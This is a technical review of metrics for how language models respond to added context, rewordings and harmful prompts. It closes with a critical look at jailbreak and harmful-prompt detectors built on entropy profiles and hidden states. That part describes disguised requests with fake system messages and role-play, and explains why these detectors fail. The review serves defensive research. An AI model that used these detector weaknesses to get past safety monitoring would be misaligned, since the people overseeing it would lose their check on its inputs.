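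The case for a targeted score is strongest in their last experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct placed sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, and the target was the experts' average rating. Adding technical definitions moved its ratings closer to the experts' by only 0.011 on social policy and 0.016 on economic policy. Adding five examples with expert ratings moved them 0.062 closer on social policy but 0.072 further away on economic policy. A KL divergence would have shown that the examples affected both topics, but not that they made the economic ratings worse.

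### Grouping answers by meaning

Both teams used the next-token distribution in place of the whole answer, and both warn that it can mislead when two answers start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, proposed a coherent persuasion score that uses complete answers. They sample ten answers with the context and ten without it. Another language model then groups the answers in each set by meaning. They average the token distributions over all answers and positions in each group to get one distribution per group. The score is the average KL divergence over all pairs with one group from each set.

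They applied it to three models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2. The table lists their figures in that order. The questions covered static facts, temporal facts that editors had changed on Wikidata, and disputable facts over which Wikipedia editors had reverted each other's edits. The contexts were Wikipedia passages, either unchanged or with a different answer inserted.

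| Facts | Coherent persuasion score | Answers that switched to the context's |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.87, 5.86, 4.16 | 78%, 71%, 61% |
| Temporal | 6.59, 5.63, 3.96 | 61%, 52%, 45% |
| Disputable | 5.60, 4.11, 3.40 | 64%, 63%, 60% |

Static facts were the easiest to override with added context. In the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026), one of the researchers, calls this counter-intuitive, since a model has presumably seen more conflicting statements about facts that change. It is also inconvenient, because people add documents to a prompt mainly to update those changing facts.

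In all three models, though, temporal facts had higher scores than disputable ones, but their answers switched less often. The coherent persuasion score doesn't measure direction either, so it can be high even when the model's answer moves to something other than the context's answer.

The score can also be above zero even when the context does nothing. Suppose a model's answers fall into the same two groups with and without the context, and the KL divergence between the groups is 6 nats in either direction. Two of the four pairs score 0 and two score 6, so the average is 3 nats, not much below some values in the table. A model that is uncertain without the context can therefore look persuadable. The average also gives a group with one answer the same weight as a group with nine. Since the KL divergences compare tokens, two groups with the same meaning but different words still score above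 zero.

A simpler approach that avoids these problems would be to sort all twenty answers into groups by meaning, count how many from each set fall into each group, and compute the JSD between the two sets' frequencies. Different wordings of the same answer would count as one, and the JSD would be zero if the frequencies were the same. However, ten answers per set would give only a rough estimate.

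### Real documents and unrelated sentences

Most of these contexts were short statements or text written for the experiment. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) used 5,490 pairs of fact-checked claims and passages, with most of the passages retrieved from the web. They object that a change in the output distribution may be unrelated to what the passage states. For their own score, they take the change in the probability of each of "True", "False" and "None" and divide it by the largest possible change in that direction. They count changes that agree with the passage as positive and others as negative, then average the three.

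Unlike the film experiment, this corrects for different starting points, but it also inflates tiny changes. If "None" falls from 0.002 to 0.001, that counts as half of the largest possible fall.

On two synthetic data sets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B often moved away from the answer that a refuting passage supported, but they rarely did so with real passages. No single property of a passage predicted its influence well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the effect of assertive wording that Du and colleagues had found was close to zero in the real documents.

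Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove context instead of adding it. In *Attributing Response to Context*, they delete one sentence at a time from the retrieved text and add up the JSD between the next-token distributions with and without that sentence, along the model's original response. The response presumably depends on the sentence with the highest total. Direction matters less here, because the goal is to find which sentence the model used, not whether it helped. The method identified the sentence that contains the answer about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods. It could fail when two sentences state the same fact, because deleting one leaves the other for the model to use.

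Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) report both distance and direction in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four large models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 groups defined by language and country. Their measure of direction, like the targeted score, is the distance to a target before the change minus the distance after it. They use the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

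| Model | Shift when the prompt names the user's country | Movement towards people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 |

The shifts are nearly equal, but Gemini moved somewhat closer to people's answers while Qwen moved slightly away. When the prompt asked the models to predict how a person from that country would answer, all four moved closer, by 0.019 to 0.075. The number of responses implies that each model gave one answer per prompt, group and question. A single answer can't match a divided population, which limits how close the models can get. If 62% of people choose one of two options, the best single answer is still 0.38 away in total variation.

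Any added text may change an answer a little, so these scores also need a baseline. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. Five models filled in "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." The researchers then added either a sentence with a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic, or an unrelated sentence without pronouns. They computed the KL divergence of the answers with each addition from the original answers.

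The unrelated sentences also shifted the answers. In four models, this shift was smaller on average than the shift caused by the customer's pronoun, so the pronoun had an effect beyond that of adding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was not consistently smaller, so a high persuasion score in that model could have come from almost any extra sentence.

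## The same question in different wordings

Ideally, rewording a question would not change a model's distribution over answers, because the meaning stays the same. An extra sentence, by contrast, can give the model something new to respond to. Since a question can be worded in dozens of ways, researchers have to combine many comparisons into one score.

### A log ratio for every pair

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an early score of this kind, a prompt sensitivity index. The model writes one response yⱼ to each of N wordings xⱼ. The score compares how probable each response is after its own wording and after each of the others:

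ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) | ln P(yⱼ | xⱼ) − ln P(yⱼ | xᵢ) |

Here Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a dataset.

Without the absolute value, and with responses sampled at random, each term in a POSIX score would be a one-response estimate of the KL divergence over whole responses, divided by the response's length. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 after one wording and 0.6 after another, and otherwise answers "no". For responses to the first wording, the log ratio is −0.18 for "yes" and 0.22 for "no". These nearly cancel in the KL divergence, which is 0.02 nats, but their average absolute value is 0.20. For small changes in a one-token answer, the absolute version is about twice the total variation, so it shrinks in proportion to the change, while KL shrinks with the square of the change. A POSIX score is therefore usually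 higher than the KL divergence per token.

The score can also be high when every response is the same. If a model answers "Paris" to two wordings of a question, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, both terms are 0.41. Chatterjee and colleagues intended this, because they consider a model sensitive if its confidence depends on the wording.

The study tested eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the layout and fixed text around the question) and 20 paraphrases. Comparing the original and 20 variants requires 441 response probabilities (21 × 21) per question. On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had the largest effect, with scores from 0.81 to 1.67, compared with 0.11 to 0.83 for paraphrases. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the highest score in six of the eight models.

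Comparing the two kinds of task is harder, because the models wrote five tokens for a multiple-choice question and 30 for an open-ended one. Llama-3-8B scored 1.11 for templates on multiple-choice questions and 0.25 for paraphrases on open-ended ones. Multiplying these scores by the response lengths gives 5.5 and 7.5, which reverses their order. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by length so that responses of different lengths can be compared, but this works only if the prompt's wording affects late tokens as much as early ones. It probably affects them less, because late tokens also depend on the response so far.

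Adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the template score of Mistral-7B from 1.22 to 0.20 and that of Llama-2-7B from 1.12 to 0.51. Much of the sensitivity may therefore have been uncertainty about the answer format, which an example resolves. But the score of the instruction-tuned Mistral hardly fell, from 1.46 to 1.39. Instruction tuning often raised the score. For paraphrased open-ended instructions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.25 and its chat version 0.66. A model with sharper distributions has larger log ratios for the same disagreement, so the higher score need not mean that the chat version's answers changed more.

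### Averaging over pairs or pooling the wordings

JSD extends to any number of distributions. With M as the average of all N of them,

JSD(P₁, …, P_N) = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖M)

This is the mutual information between wording and answer. It is the same quantity as Du and colleagues' susceptibility score, with wordings in place of contexts, and it can reach ln N. Another option is to compute the ordinary JSD for each pair of wordings and average the results. The table shows both measures for a question with three possible answers, A, B and C.

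| | One wording differs | All three differ |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Wording 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| Wording 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
| JSD of each pair | 0, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 |
| Average over pairs | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| One JSD over all three | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Pairs with different top answers | 67% | 100% |

The pairwise average is the same in both cases, although one model gives two different answers and the other three. A pair can contribute at most ln 2, however many other answers there are. The pooled JSD is higher in the right-hand column because it includes the third answer.

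In the left-hand column, the average pairwise JSD is exactly ln 2 times the share of pairs with different answers. This always holds when the model is certain of its answer to each wording, so the average JSD gives the same information as a count of changed answers. When the model is uncertain, as in the right-hand column, the average JSD may no longer be proportional to the share of pairs with different answers.

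The pooled value also tends to rise with the number of wordings. When the differences are small, it is about 4/3 of the pairwise average for three wordings and approaches twice the average for many. Pooled scores are therefore comparable only between questions with the same number of wordings. The pairwise average estimates the JSD between two randomly chosen wordings, however many the researcher has collected, so it is the better choice for datasets with different numbers of templates. The values for individual pairs are still worth keeping because they show whether a single wording is responsible for a high average.

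### Training models to ignore the wording

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, used the pairwise average to test whether training can make models less sensitive to wording. He fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, most with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task.

The simplest training method mixed the templates at random. PPCL added the average pairwise JSD to the training loss, which directly penalizes a model for answering differently after different templates. CoIN pulled together the hidden states for the same question in different templates and pushed apart those for different questions. Prompt-TIES, one of two similar methods by Sadrieh, computed a separate gradient for each template. For each parameter, it then averaged only the gradients that pointed in the prevailing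 direction.

Sadrieh measured JSD in two ways. One uses the distribution over the first token of the response. The other gives the model the correct answer token by token, averages its next-token distributions over all positions, and compares the averages. He warns that the second method can make the model look consistent even when its own answers differ. Suppose the correct answer is "the red car", but one wording would lead the model to write "a blue van". Once given "the red", the model may well predict "car" after either wording. Because the model receives the correct token at every step, an early difference can't grow as it would in a response the model writes itself.

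Averaging over positions can hide differences too. If a model predicts A and then B after one wording, but B and then A after the other, the two averages are identical and their JSD is zero. The first-token version avoids both problems but compares only how the responses begin. In these experiments the two versions gave similar results, which Sadrieh attributes to the answers being short.

He measured contrast in the hidden states by taking the last-layer cosine similarity between different wordings of one question and subtracting the similarity between different questions. A high contrast means that the question affects the hidden state more than the wording does. The table shows the results for Llama3.2-1B on the unseen tasks.

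| Training method | First-token JSD | Hidden-state contrast at the end of the prompt | Variance across wordings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed templates | 0.084 | 0.24 | 0.090 | 0.534 |
| PPCL | 0.088 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0.524 |
| CoIN | 0.073 | 0.21 | 0.099 | 0.514 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.083 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.518 |

The score measures how much the generated answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The variance is the average of the per-question variances, over questions that the model could answer in at least one wording. Computing it per question matters because the best template for one question is often not the best for another. Averaging the scores over questions first removes, on average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst templates.

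CoIN had the lowest JSD of the four methods but the highest variance. Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by almost two thirds while JSD hardly changed. So on new tasks, JSD was a poor guide to whether answer quality depended on the wording. Prompt-TIES helped less when the model ranked given answers instead of writing one, with a variance of 0.151 against 0.165 for mixed templates.

JSD's rank correlation with the variance, averaged over the four models, was 0.71 on new examples of the training tasks and 0.13 on unseen tasks. Each correlation covers only seven training methods, so both figures are rough. In Llama3.2-1B, PPCL lowered JSD on the training tasks to 0.024, compared with 0.032 for mixed templates, but this advantage did not carry over to unseen tasks. In the larger Llama, PPCL had the lowest variance of all methods on unseen tasks, while in both Qwen models it had a lower average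 score than mixed templates.

CoIN raised the hidden-state contrast to between 0.74 and 0.79, but only at the last token of the correct answer, which was the token the training targeted. Sadrieh then moved the training to the last token of the prompt in the two smallest models. The contrast there rose to 0.61, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other, and the variance did not improve. So bringing the hidden states for different wordings together did not by itself make the answers more consistent.

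### The probability of the right answer

When the right answer is known, researchers can track just the probability the model gives it. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* with 155 physics problems, each in four versions that differ only in one irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor, or in the units used for the same quantity. A computer algebra program confirmed for every problem that the change does not affect the answer.

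Their main measure is the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer y* from a base version x₀ to any other version xⱼ:

S = maxⱼ [ ln P(y* | x₀) − ln P(y* | xⱼ) ]

They also define the share of pairs of versions whose generated answers differ, and the average pairwise JSD between the distributions over answers. They prefer the fall in log-probability because it doesn't require a program to extract an answer from the generated text, doesn't depend on how the model samples its tokens, and has a sign, so a rise in confidence doesn't count as sensitivity. JSD would require either many sampled answers or a restricted list of possible ones, and both introduce error.

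Mishra and colleagues did not compute the JSD, so their results cannot show whether all three measures agree. The other two measures often disagree, as these cases show.

| Problem and irrelevant detail | Model | Fall (nats) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy, with a floor area | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.03 | 0% |
| Centripetal force, with a wall temperature | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.30 | 0% |
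| Torque, with the torque of a separate system | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.03 | 83% |
| The same torque problem | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00 | 0% |

In the kinetic energy problem, Qwen gave the right answer every time, but the probability of that answer fell by a factor of 2.8. In the next problem, Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, and the probability of the right answer, 18 newtons, fell most when the wall temperature was 18 °C. Qwen's answer can also change without the right answer becoming less likely. When the torque of the separate system rose from 3.5 to 10 newton metres, Qwen's answer changed from 13.86 to 8, both wrong, while the probability of the right answer increased slightly.

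The torque problem also shows a weakness of JSD, the preferred measure. In the base version, Qwen assigned the right answer, 6.928, a log-probability of −45.5, or a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A further fall of 10 nats would barely change JSD because it would shift almost no probability. JSD would instead reflect changes among the wrong answers. Notation may partly explain the low probability, because the researchers scored the string "6.928 N*m", while Qwen writes the unit as "N.m".

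S also depends on which version is the base. If the four log-probabilities are −3, −1, −1 and −1, S is −2 with the first version as the base, and the problem counts as stable. With any other version as the base, S is 2, which is above the 0.5 threshold for a sensitive problem. By that threshold, Qwen was sensitive on 50% of 140 problems and Llama on 23%, but those figures could change with another base.

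Even when a model has only two possible answers, JSD can be higher for a prompt change that leaves the top answer the same than for one that changes it. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the top answer changes but the JSD is only 0.0002 nats. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same and the JSD is 0.14. The results of *Compared to What?* (2026), which reports JSD and the rate of changed answers as increases over a baseline, show something similar. For a prompt change labelled "uncertain", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 12 percentage points more often than the baseline on one task and 8 points more often on another, but the increase in JSD was smaller on the first task (0.021 against 0.045). In the 70-billion-parameter version, both increases were larger on the first task.

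### Do rewordings cluster inside the model?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain these differences from the hidden states. They treat the layers above a given one as a smooth function of the hidden state h. For a small change in h, the change in the log-probability of an answer y is roughly the dot product of the gradient with the change in h. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

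| ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) | ≲ ‖∇ ln P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two wordings. The bound is approximate because it leaves out all higher-order terms, which may be large when the states are far apart.

Liu and Chu computed the bound for 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. They conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

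The comparison with the classifier is uneven. They rescaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 means that they did not rescale the language models' vectors. Hidden states generally get longer with depth, as the study of residual stream norms found, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. Clustering also depends on how far apart different questions are. Sadrieh's contrast takes this into account and ignores length. At the end of the prompt, it was positive for all of his models on unseen tasks, at 0.61 in the two he had trained to raise it there and 0.02 to 0.26 in the others. So in the last layer, wordings of the same question were still closer together than different questions, though only barely in some models. However, his models were fine-tuned, most of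 them on several templates per task.

A high bound also doesn't imply a large difference in the output. The difference in log-probability is the same whichever layer the bound is computed from, so a bound that rises through the layers only becomes less informative. In one of Liu and Chu's checks, replacing the right answer with a random digit raised the bound but made the actual difference in log-probability much smaller.

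They report that the average bound rises with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on how often a model answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly. The relationship holds within each family of models, but each family has only two or three members, and a line fits any two points perfectly.

Their strongest evidence comes from activation patching, in which they replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of its rewording. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 nats without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way up the network, 1.06 halfway up and 0.73 three quarters of the way up, so the replaced states carry part of the difference. The rest must reach the output through other token positions, because replacing the states at every position would have reduced the difference to exactly zero. A bound based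 on a single hidden state ignores those other positions. As with the ambiguous words, later patches would have a greater effect for any two prompts.

Distances between hidden states may rank kinds of rewording differently from output measures. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did. On the same collection of open-ended instructions, POSIX, an output measure, was higher for paraphrases than for spelling errors in six of eight models. However, Liu and Chu replaced only one to three words in their paraphrases, while Chatterjee and colleagues had the whole question rephrased. Computing both measures on the same prompts and models would show whether the rankings conflict.

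## Harmful and ordinary requests: confidence across layers

Researchers compare harmful and ordinary requests to find differences in the model's internal representations that could expose an attack before the model answers. A large divergence between two requests doesn't show that one is harmful, because any two requests on different subjects lead to different next tokens. Several studies therefore reduce the distribution at each layer to one number, the confidence of the prediction, and compare how it changes across layers for the two kinds of request.

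### One number per layer

The simplest such number is the probability of the most likely token under the logit lens. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, used it to follow three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as they judged whether news articles were real or fake by answering A or B. But in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word, so a high value there did not mean the model was confident about the article. Singh and colleagues therefore also computed confidence from the probabilities of A and B alone. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) instead takes the token the model finally predicts and records its probability at every layer.

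Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(P) = −Σₜ P(t) ln P(t)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Two distributions with the same top-token probability can have different entropies. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and a second token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If a thousand tokens share the rest equally, it is 4.15 nats.

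In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) call the list of entropies from the first layer to the last an entropy profile. A rise from one layer to the next generally means that the probability is spread over more tokens. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability. To compare prompts, the researchers let a model write several tokens, computed a profile for each token and joined the profiles into one list. They measured the Euclidean distance between lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) and tested whether a prompt's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class.

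They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random member of a class scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. For 2,400 prompts that asked six models to continue a story, count its words or name its main idea or subject, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98. For poems, scientific texts and chat logs, it was 0.98 to 0.99 in two models. Right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were harder to tell apart, at 0.67 to 0.74. The full profile worked better than any single layer tested. In a small Gemma model, its AUROC on the story tasks was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the middle layer alone.

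Ali and colleagues put the instruction before or after the story and scrambled the words of some stories to rule out simple cues from the wording. But each task had only two instructions, so a prompt's nearest neighbours may have contained the same instruction. The profiles also came from generated text, and a word count is a different kind of text from a story continuation. This matters for harmful requests because refusals are also a distinctive kind of text.

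### Two differences that profiles can hide

Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) after one prompt and (0.1, 0.9) after another. The entropy is 0.33 nats both times and the top token's probability is 0.9 both times, so a confidence profile shows no difference. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats. Entropy misses the change because it compares each distribution with a fixed reference instead of with the other prompt's distribution. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

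H(P) = ln V − KL(P‖U)

where U gives every token the same probability. Two distributions can be equally far from U and very far from each other.

In the fake-news study, Llama-3-8B judged 87% of the original articles in one dataset correctly. It judged 37% correctly in the most damaging set of rewrites, in which a language model had imitated the style of other publishers, yet its confidence in the upper layers stayed near 0.95. If the verdict on an article flips from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.95), the KL divergence is 2.65 nats, but confidence does not change.

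A second problem arises when researchers apply a divergence to the profiles themselves. JSD requires numbers that sum to one, so they would first have to rescale each profile. Suppose the model's confidence at four layers is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) for one prompt and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) for another. Dividing the second profile by its sum, 2, gives the first profile, so the JSD is zero even though the second prompt's confidence is twice as high at every layer.

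It is better to compare the profiles' values directly than to treat each profile as a probability distribution, because the values need not add up to a fixed total. Here the average difference is 0.25 and the Euclidean distance is 0.55. Neither measure uses the order of the layers, so a spike of confidence that moves from layer 12 to layer 13 counts as much as one that moves to layer 30. A plot of both profiles is a useful addition because it shows how far the spike moved.

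### Entropy along a harmful prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens to every token position of a prompt at eight evenly spaced layers, so they could track entropy from the start of the prompt to its end at each layer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the ordinary ones came from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak, which makes six pairs of one harmful and one ordinary dataset.

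The paper presents this as detecting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. But the three harmful collections consist mainly of plain requests, and the researchers did not check whether a model would comply with them. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models without safety training, so refusal training is unlikely to explain the results for those models.

They summarized each series of entropies in several ways. The mean ignores the order of the tokens. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation between entropy and token position, and is −1 if entropy falls at every step. Monotonicity measures how much of the change in entropy is in one direction. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so they fixed a direction for each model in advance. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six pairs.

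| Measure | Depth | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | about 69% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | last layer | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Kendall's τ | about 69% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ | last layer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mean entropy | about 69% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Mean entropy | last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the average level of entropy carries little information and that its trend over the tokens carries more, especially in the middle layers. This is a fair description of Llama and Gemma at 69% depth. At the last layer, however, mean entropy does about as well as monotonicity in Qwen and better in Llama. The mean-entropy figures come from an appendix that seems to use whichever direction works better for each pair of datasets, so they may be slightly too high.

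The advantage of the middle layers also varies by model. It is large in Gemma, but in Qwen monotonicity stays between 0.93 and 0.94 from layer 10 of 36 to the end. In Llama, monotonicity is already 0.93 at layer 4 of 32. At the first layer probed in Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt already separates harmful from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.93. The model has hardly processed the text at that point, so the prompts must differ in some simple way.

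Prompt length is one possible explanation. The appendix describes monotonicity as upward movement in entropy as a share of all movement, although the main text counts steps instead. Suppose entropy rises by 3 nats and falls by 7 over a short prompt, so the upward share is 30%. If it rises by 23 nats and falls by 27 over a longer prompt, the net fall is still 4 nats, but the upward share is 46%. The longer prompt therefore looks less like a harmful one, even if the topic is the same.

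The paper's formula omits the final rescaling of the hidden state, as the study of ambiguous words also seems to do. If the code omits it too, a hidden state with a larger norm lowers the entropy without changing which token is most likely.

In a test that bears directly on harmfulness, Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in subject and phrasing. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma. They accept that their measure reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful, and attribute the fall to overlap between the harmful and harmless prompts.

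Overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. Against StrongREJECT, it was 0.09 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen, so the harmless prompt looked more harmful in about nine out of ten comparisons. Some property therefore separates these two sets very well, but in the wrong direction. That property could again be length, since the harmless examples printed in the paper have 8 to 11 words and StrongREJECT's requests are generally longer. In Llama and Qwen, StrongREJECT was also the hardest harmful collection to distinguish from either set of ordinary prompts. The researchers leave a comparison with simple measures of length, topic and vocabulary to future work.

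### Plain and disguised requests in Llama-3.1-70B

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, compared plain harmful requests with disguised ones in the blog post *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*. He wrote 300 sets of three prompts for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 60 in each of five categories, one of which was jailbreaks. A set contains a base request, a harmful variant and a paraphrase of the base. After each prompt he forced the model to read a single space and took the hidden state at that position in all 80 layers. His score for a layer is

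cosine distance(base, variant) − cosine distance(base, paraphrase)

This quantity compares vectors rather than probability distributions, and it is negative when the paraphrase is further from the base than the harmful variant is, so it is not a divergence. It also doesn't measure confidence.

The subtraction removes the amount of change that a light rewording causes, but not the effect of particular words. Hoffend dealt with keywords only by choosing prompts without obvious ones, and he acknowledges that the model may react to others he did not notice. In one printed set about physical harm, the harmful variant names specific substances and has 23 words, while the base has 10 and the paraphrase 12. Subtracting the paraphrase's change therefore does not correct for the harmful variant's extra length and detail.

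For the four categories of plain requests, the score rose from about 0.002 in the first layer to a peak around layers 74 to 77, then fell by only 6 to 13%, ending at about 0.35 in the last layer. For disguised requests, it peaked near layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Hoffend suggests that the model may detect these attacks in its middle layers and that later layers may override the detection. He lists other explanations, chiefly that fake system messages and role-play instructions are unusual text regardless of the request they contain. He did not test harmless requests in the same wrappers, which would show whether the wrapper alone produces the peak and the fall.

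The choice of base request could also explain the whole contrast between the two profiles. In the printed example of a disguised request, the base and the variant ask for help with the same crime, and the variant only adds a fake system message, so the score measures the effect of that message. If the model refuses both, its late hidden states have to lead to similar answers and should move closer together. With plain requests, the model probably answers the harmless base and refuses the harmful variant, so the late states have to stay apart. Hoffend's program also recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with words such as "Sorry", so he could check whether the disguised requests and their bases led to the same response.

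The score can also fall because its second term, the paraphrase's distance from the base, grows. If the harmful variant stays at a distance of 0.40 from the base while the paraphrase moves from 0.10 to 0.25, the score halves from 0.30 to 0.15. Plotting the two distances separately would show which one changed.

Even if a fall at the forced space were real, the model could still hold the information at other tokens. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that became more compliant after training on harmless data. On a scale where harmless requests score 0, the harmful requests that these models went on to answer had a median of 0.39 at the last token of the chat template, but scored 0.95 at the tokens of the request itself.

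The growth with depth for plain requests has some independent support. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how far hidden states extend along a direction associated with harm. The average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for 500 harmful prompts per model, but stayed near zero for 500 harmless ones. Larger hidden-state norms in later layers would magnify any such difference, so the rise alone does not show that recognition of harm improves with depth.

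### Harm, topic, length or style

Length is the easiest of these to control. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares how a geometric property of hidden states varies across layers, kept only malicious and harmless prompts that were 500 to 1,000 tokens long. This avoids comparing a ten-word request with a page of text, though lengths can still differ by up to a factor of two.

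Controlling for topic and phrasing requires rewritten prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer hidden states to recognize malicious prompts. These were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was mostly above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For prompts from AdvBench, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 21% of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence structure, the figure rose to 96%. The classifier had evidently learned the form of the requests. High accuracy on such datasets is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain information about harm, although they may still contain it. Nikolenko and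 colleagues could apply their entropy measures to the same rewritten prompts.

The choice of ordinary prompts alone can decide the result. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a different entropy, which describes how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems very well over broad ranges of layers in most of the ten models. With general harmless instructions as the ordinary prompts, its performance was close to chance at many layers and below chance at some.

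The same team also tested confidence in the output, on 650 attack prompts and 550 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. They set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless prompts in the training data would trigger it while the model wrote up to 32 tokens. Averaged over three models and seven kinds of attack, next-token entropy caught 16.0% of the attack prompts and the top token's probability caught 14.8%, while attention entropy caught 75.1%. These figures suggest that neither low nor high confidence is a general mark of a harmful request. The AUROC of 0.91 for mean entropy in Llama's last layer came from much easier comparisons.

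Style can change a confidence profile even when the content stays the same. In the fake-news study, Singh and colleagues compared articles with rewrites that kept the facts, and measured the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Neutral and objective rewrites changed this gap by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones widened it by 0.22 to 0.40, mostly in the upper layers. Disguised requests often use dramatic role-play or urgent commands, so differences between their profiles and those of ordinary questions may come from tone. The researchers caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and that its sensational prose may be unusually uniform.

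## Distances between sets of hidden states

Entropy and confidence reduce each layer to one number. Researchers can instead compare the hidden states themselves, for example to see whether the vectors from harmful requests are separated from those from ordinary requests. Two measures for this are the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The main difficulty is working out how large a distance would arise by chance.

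### Hidden states as samples

A set of hidden states can come from one prompt or from many. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) forms one set per prompt from the states of all its tokens at one layer. A set from many prompts may contain a single state per prompt, such as the last token's. In both cases, researchers treat the n vectors in the set as draws from an unknown distribution and give each a probability of 1/n.

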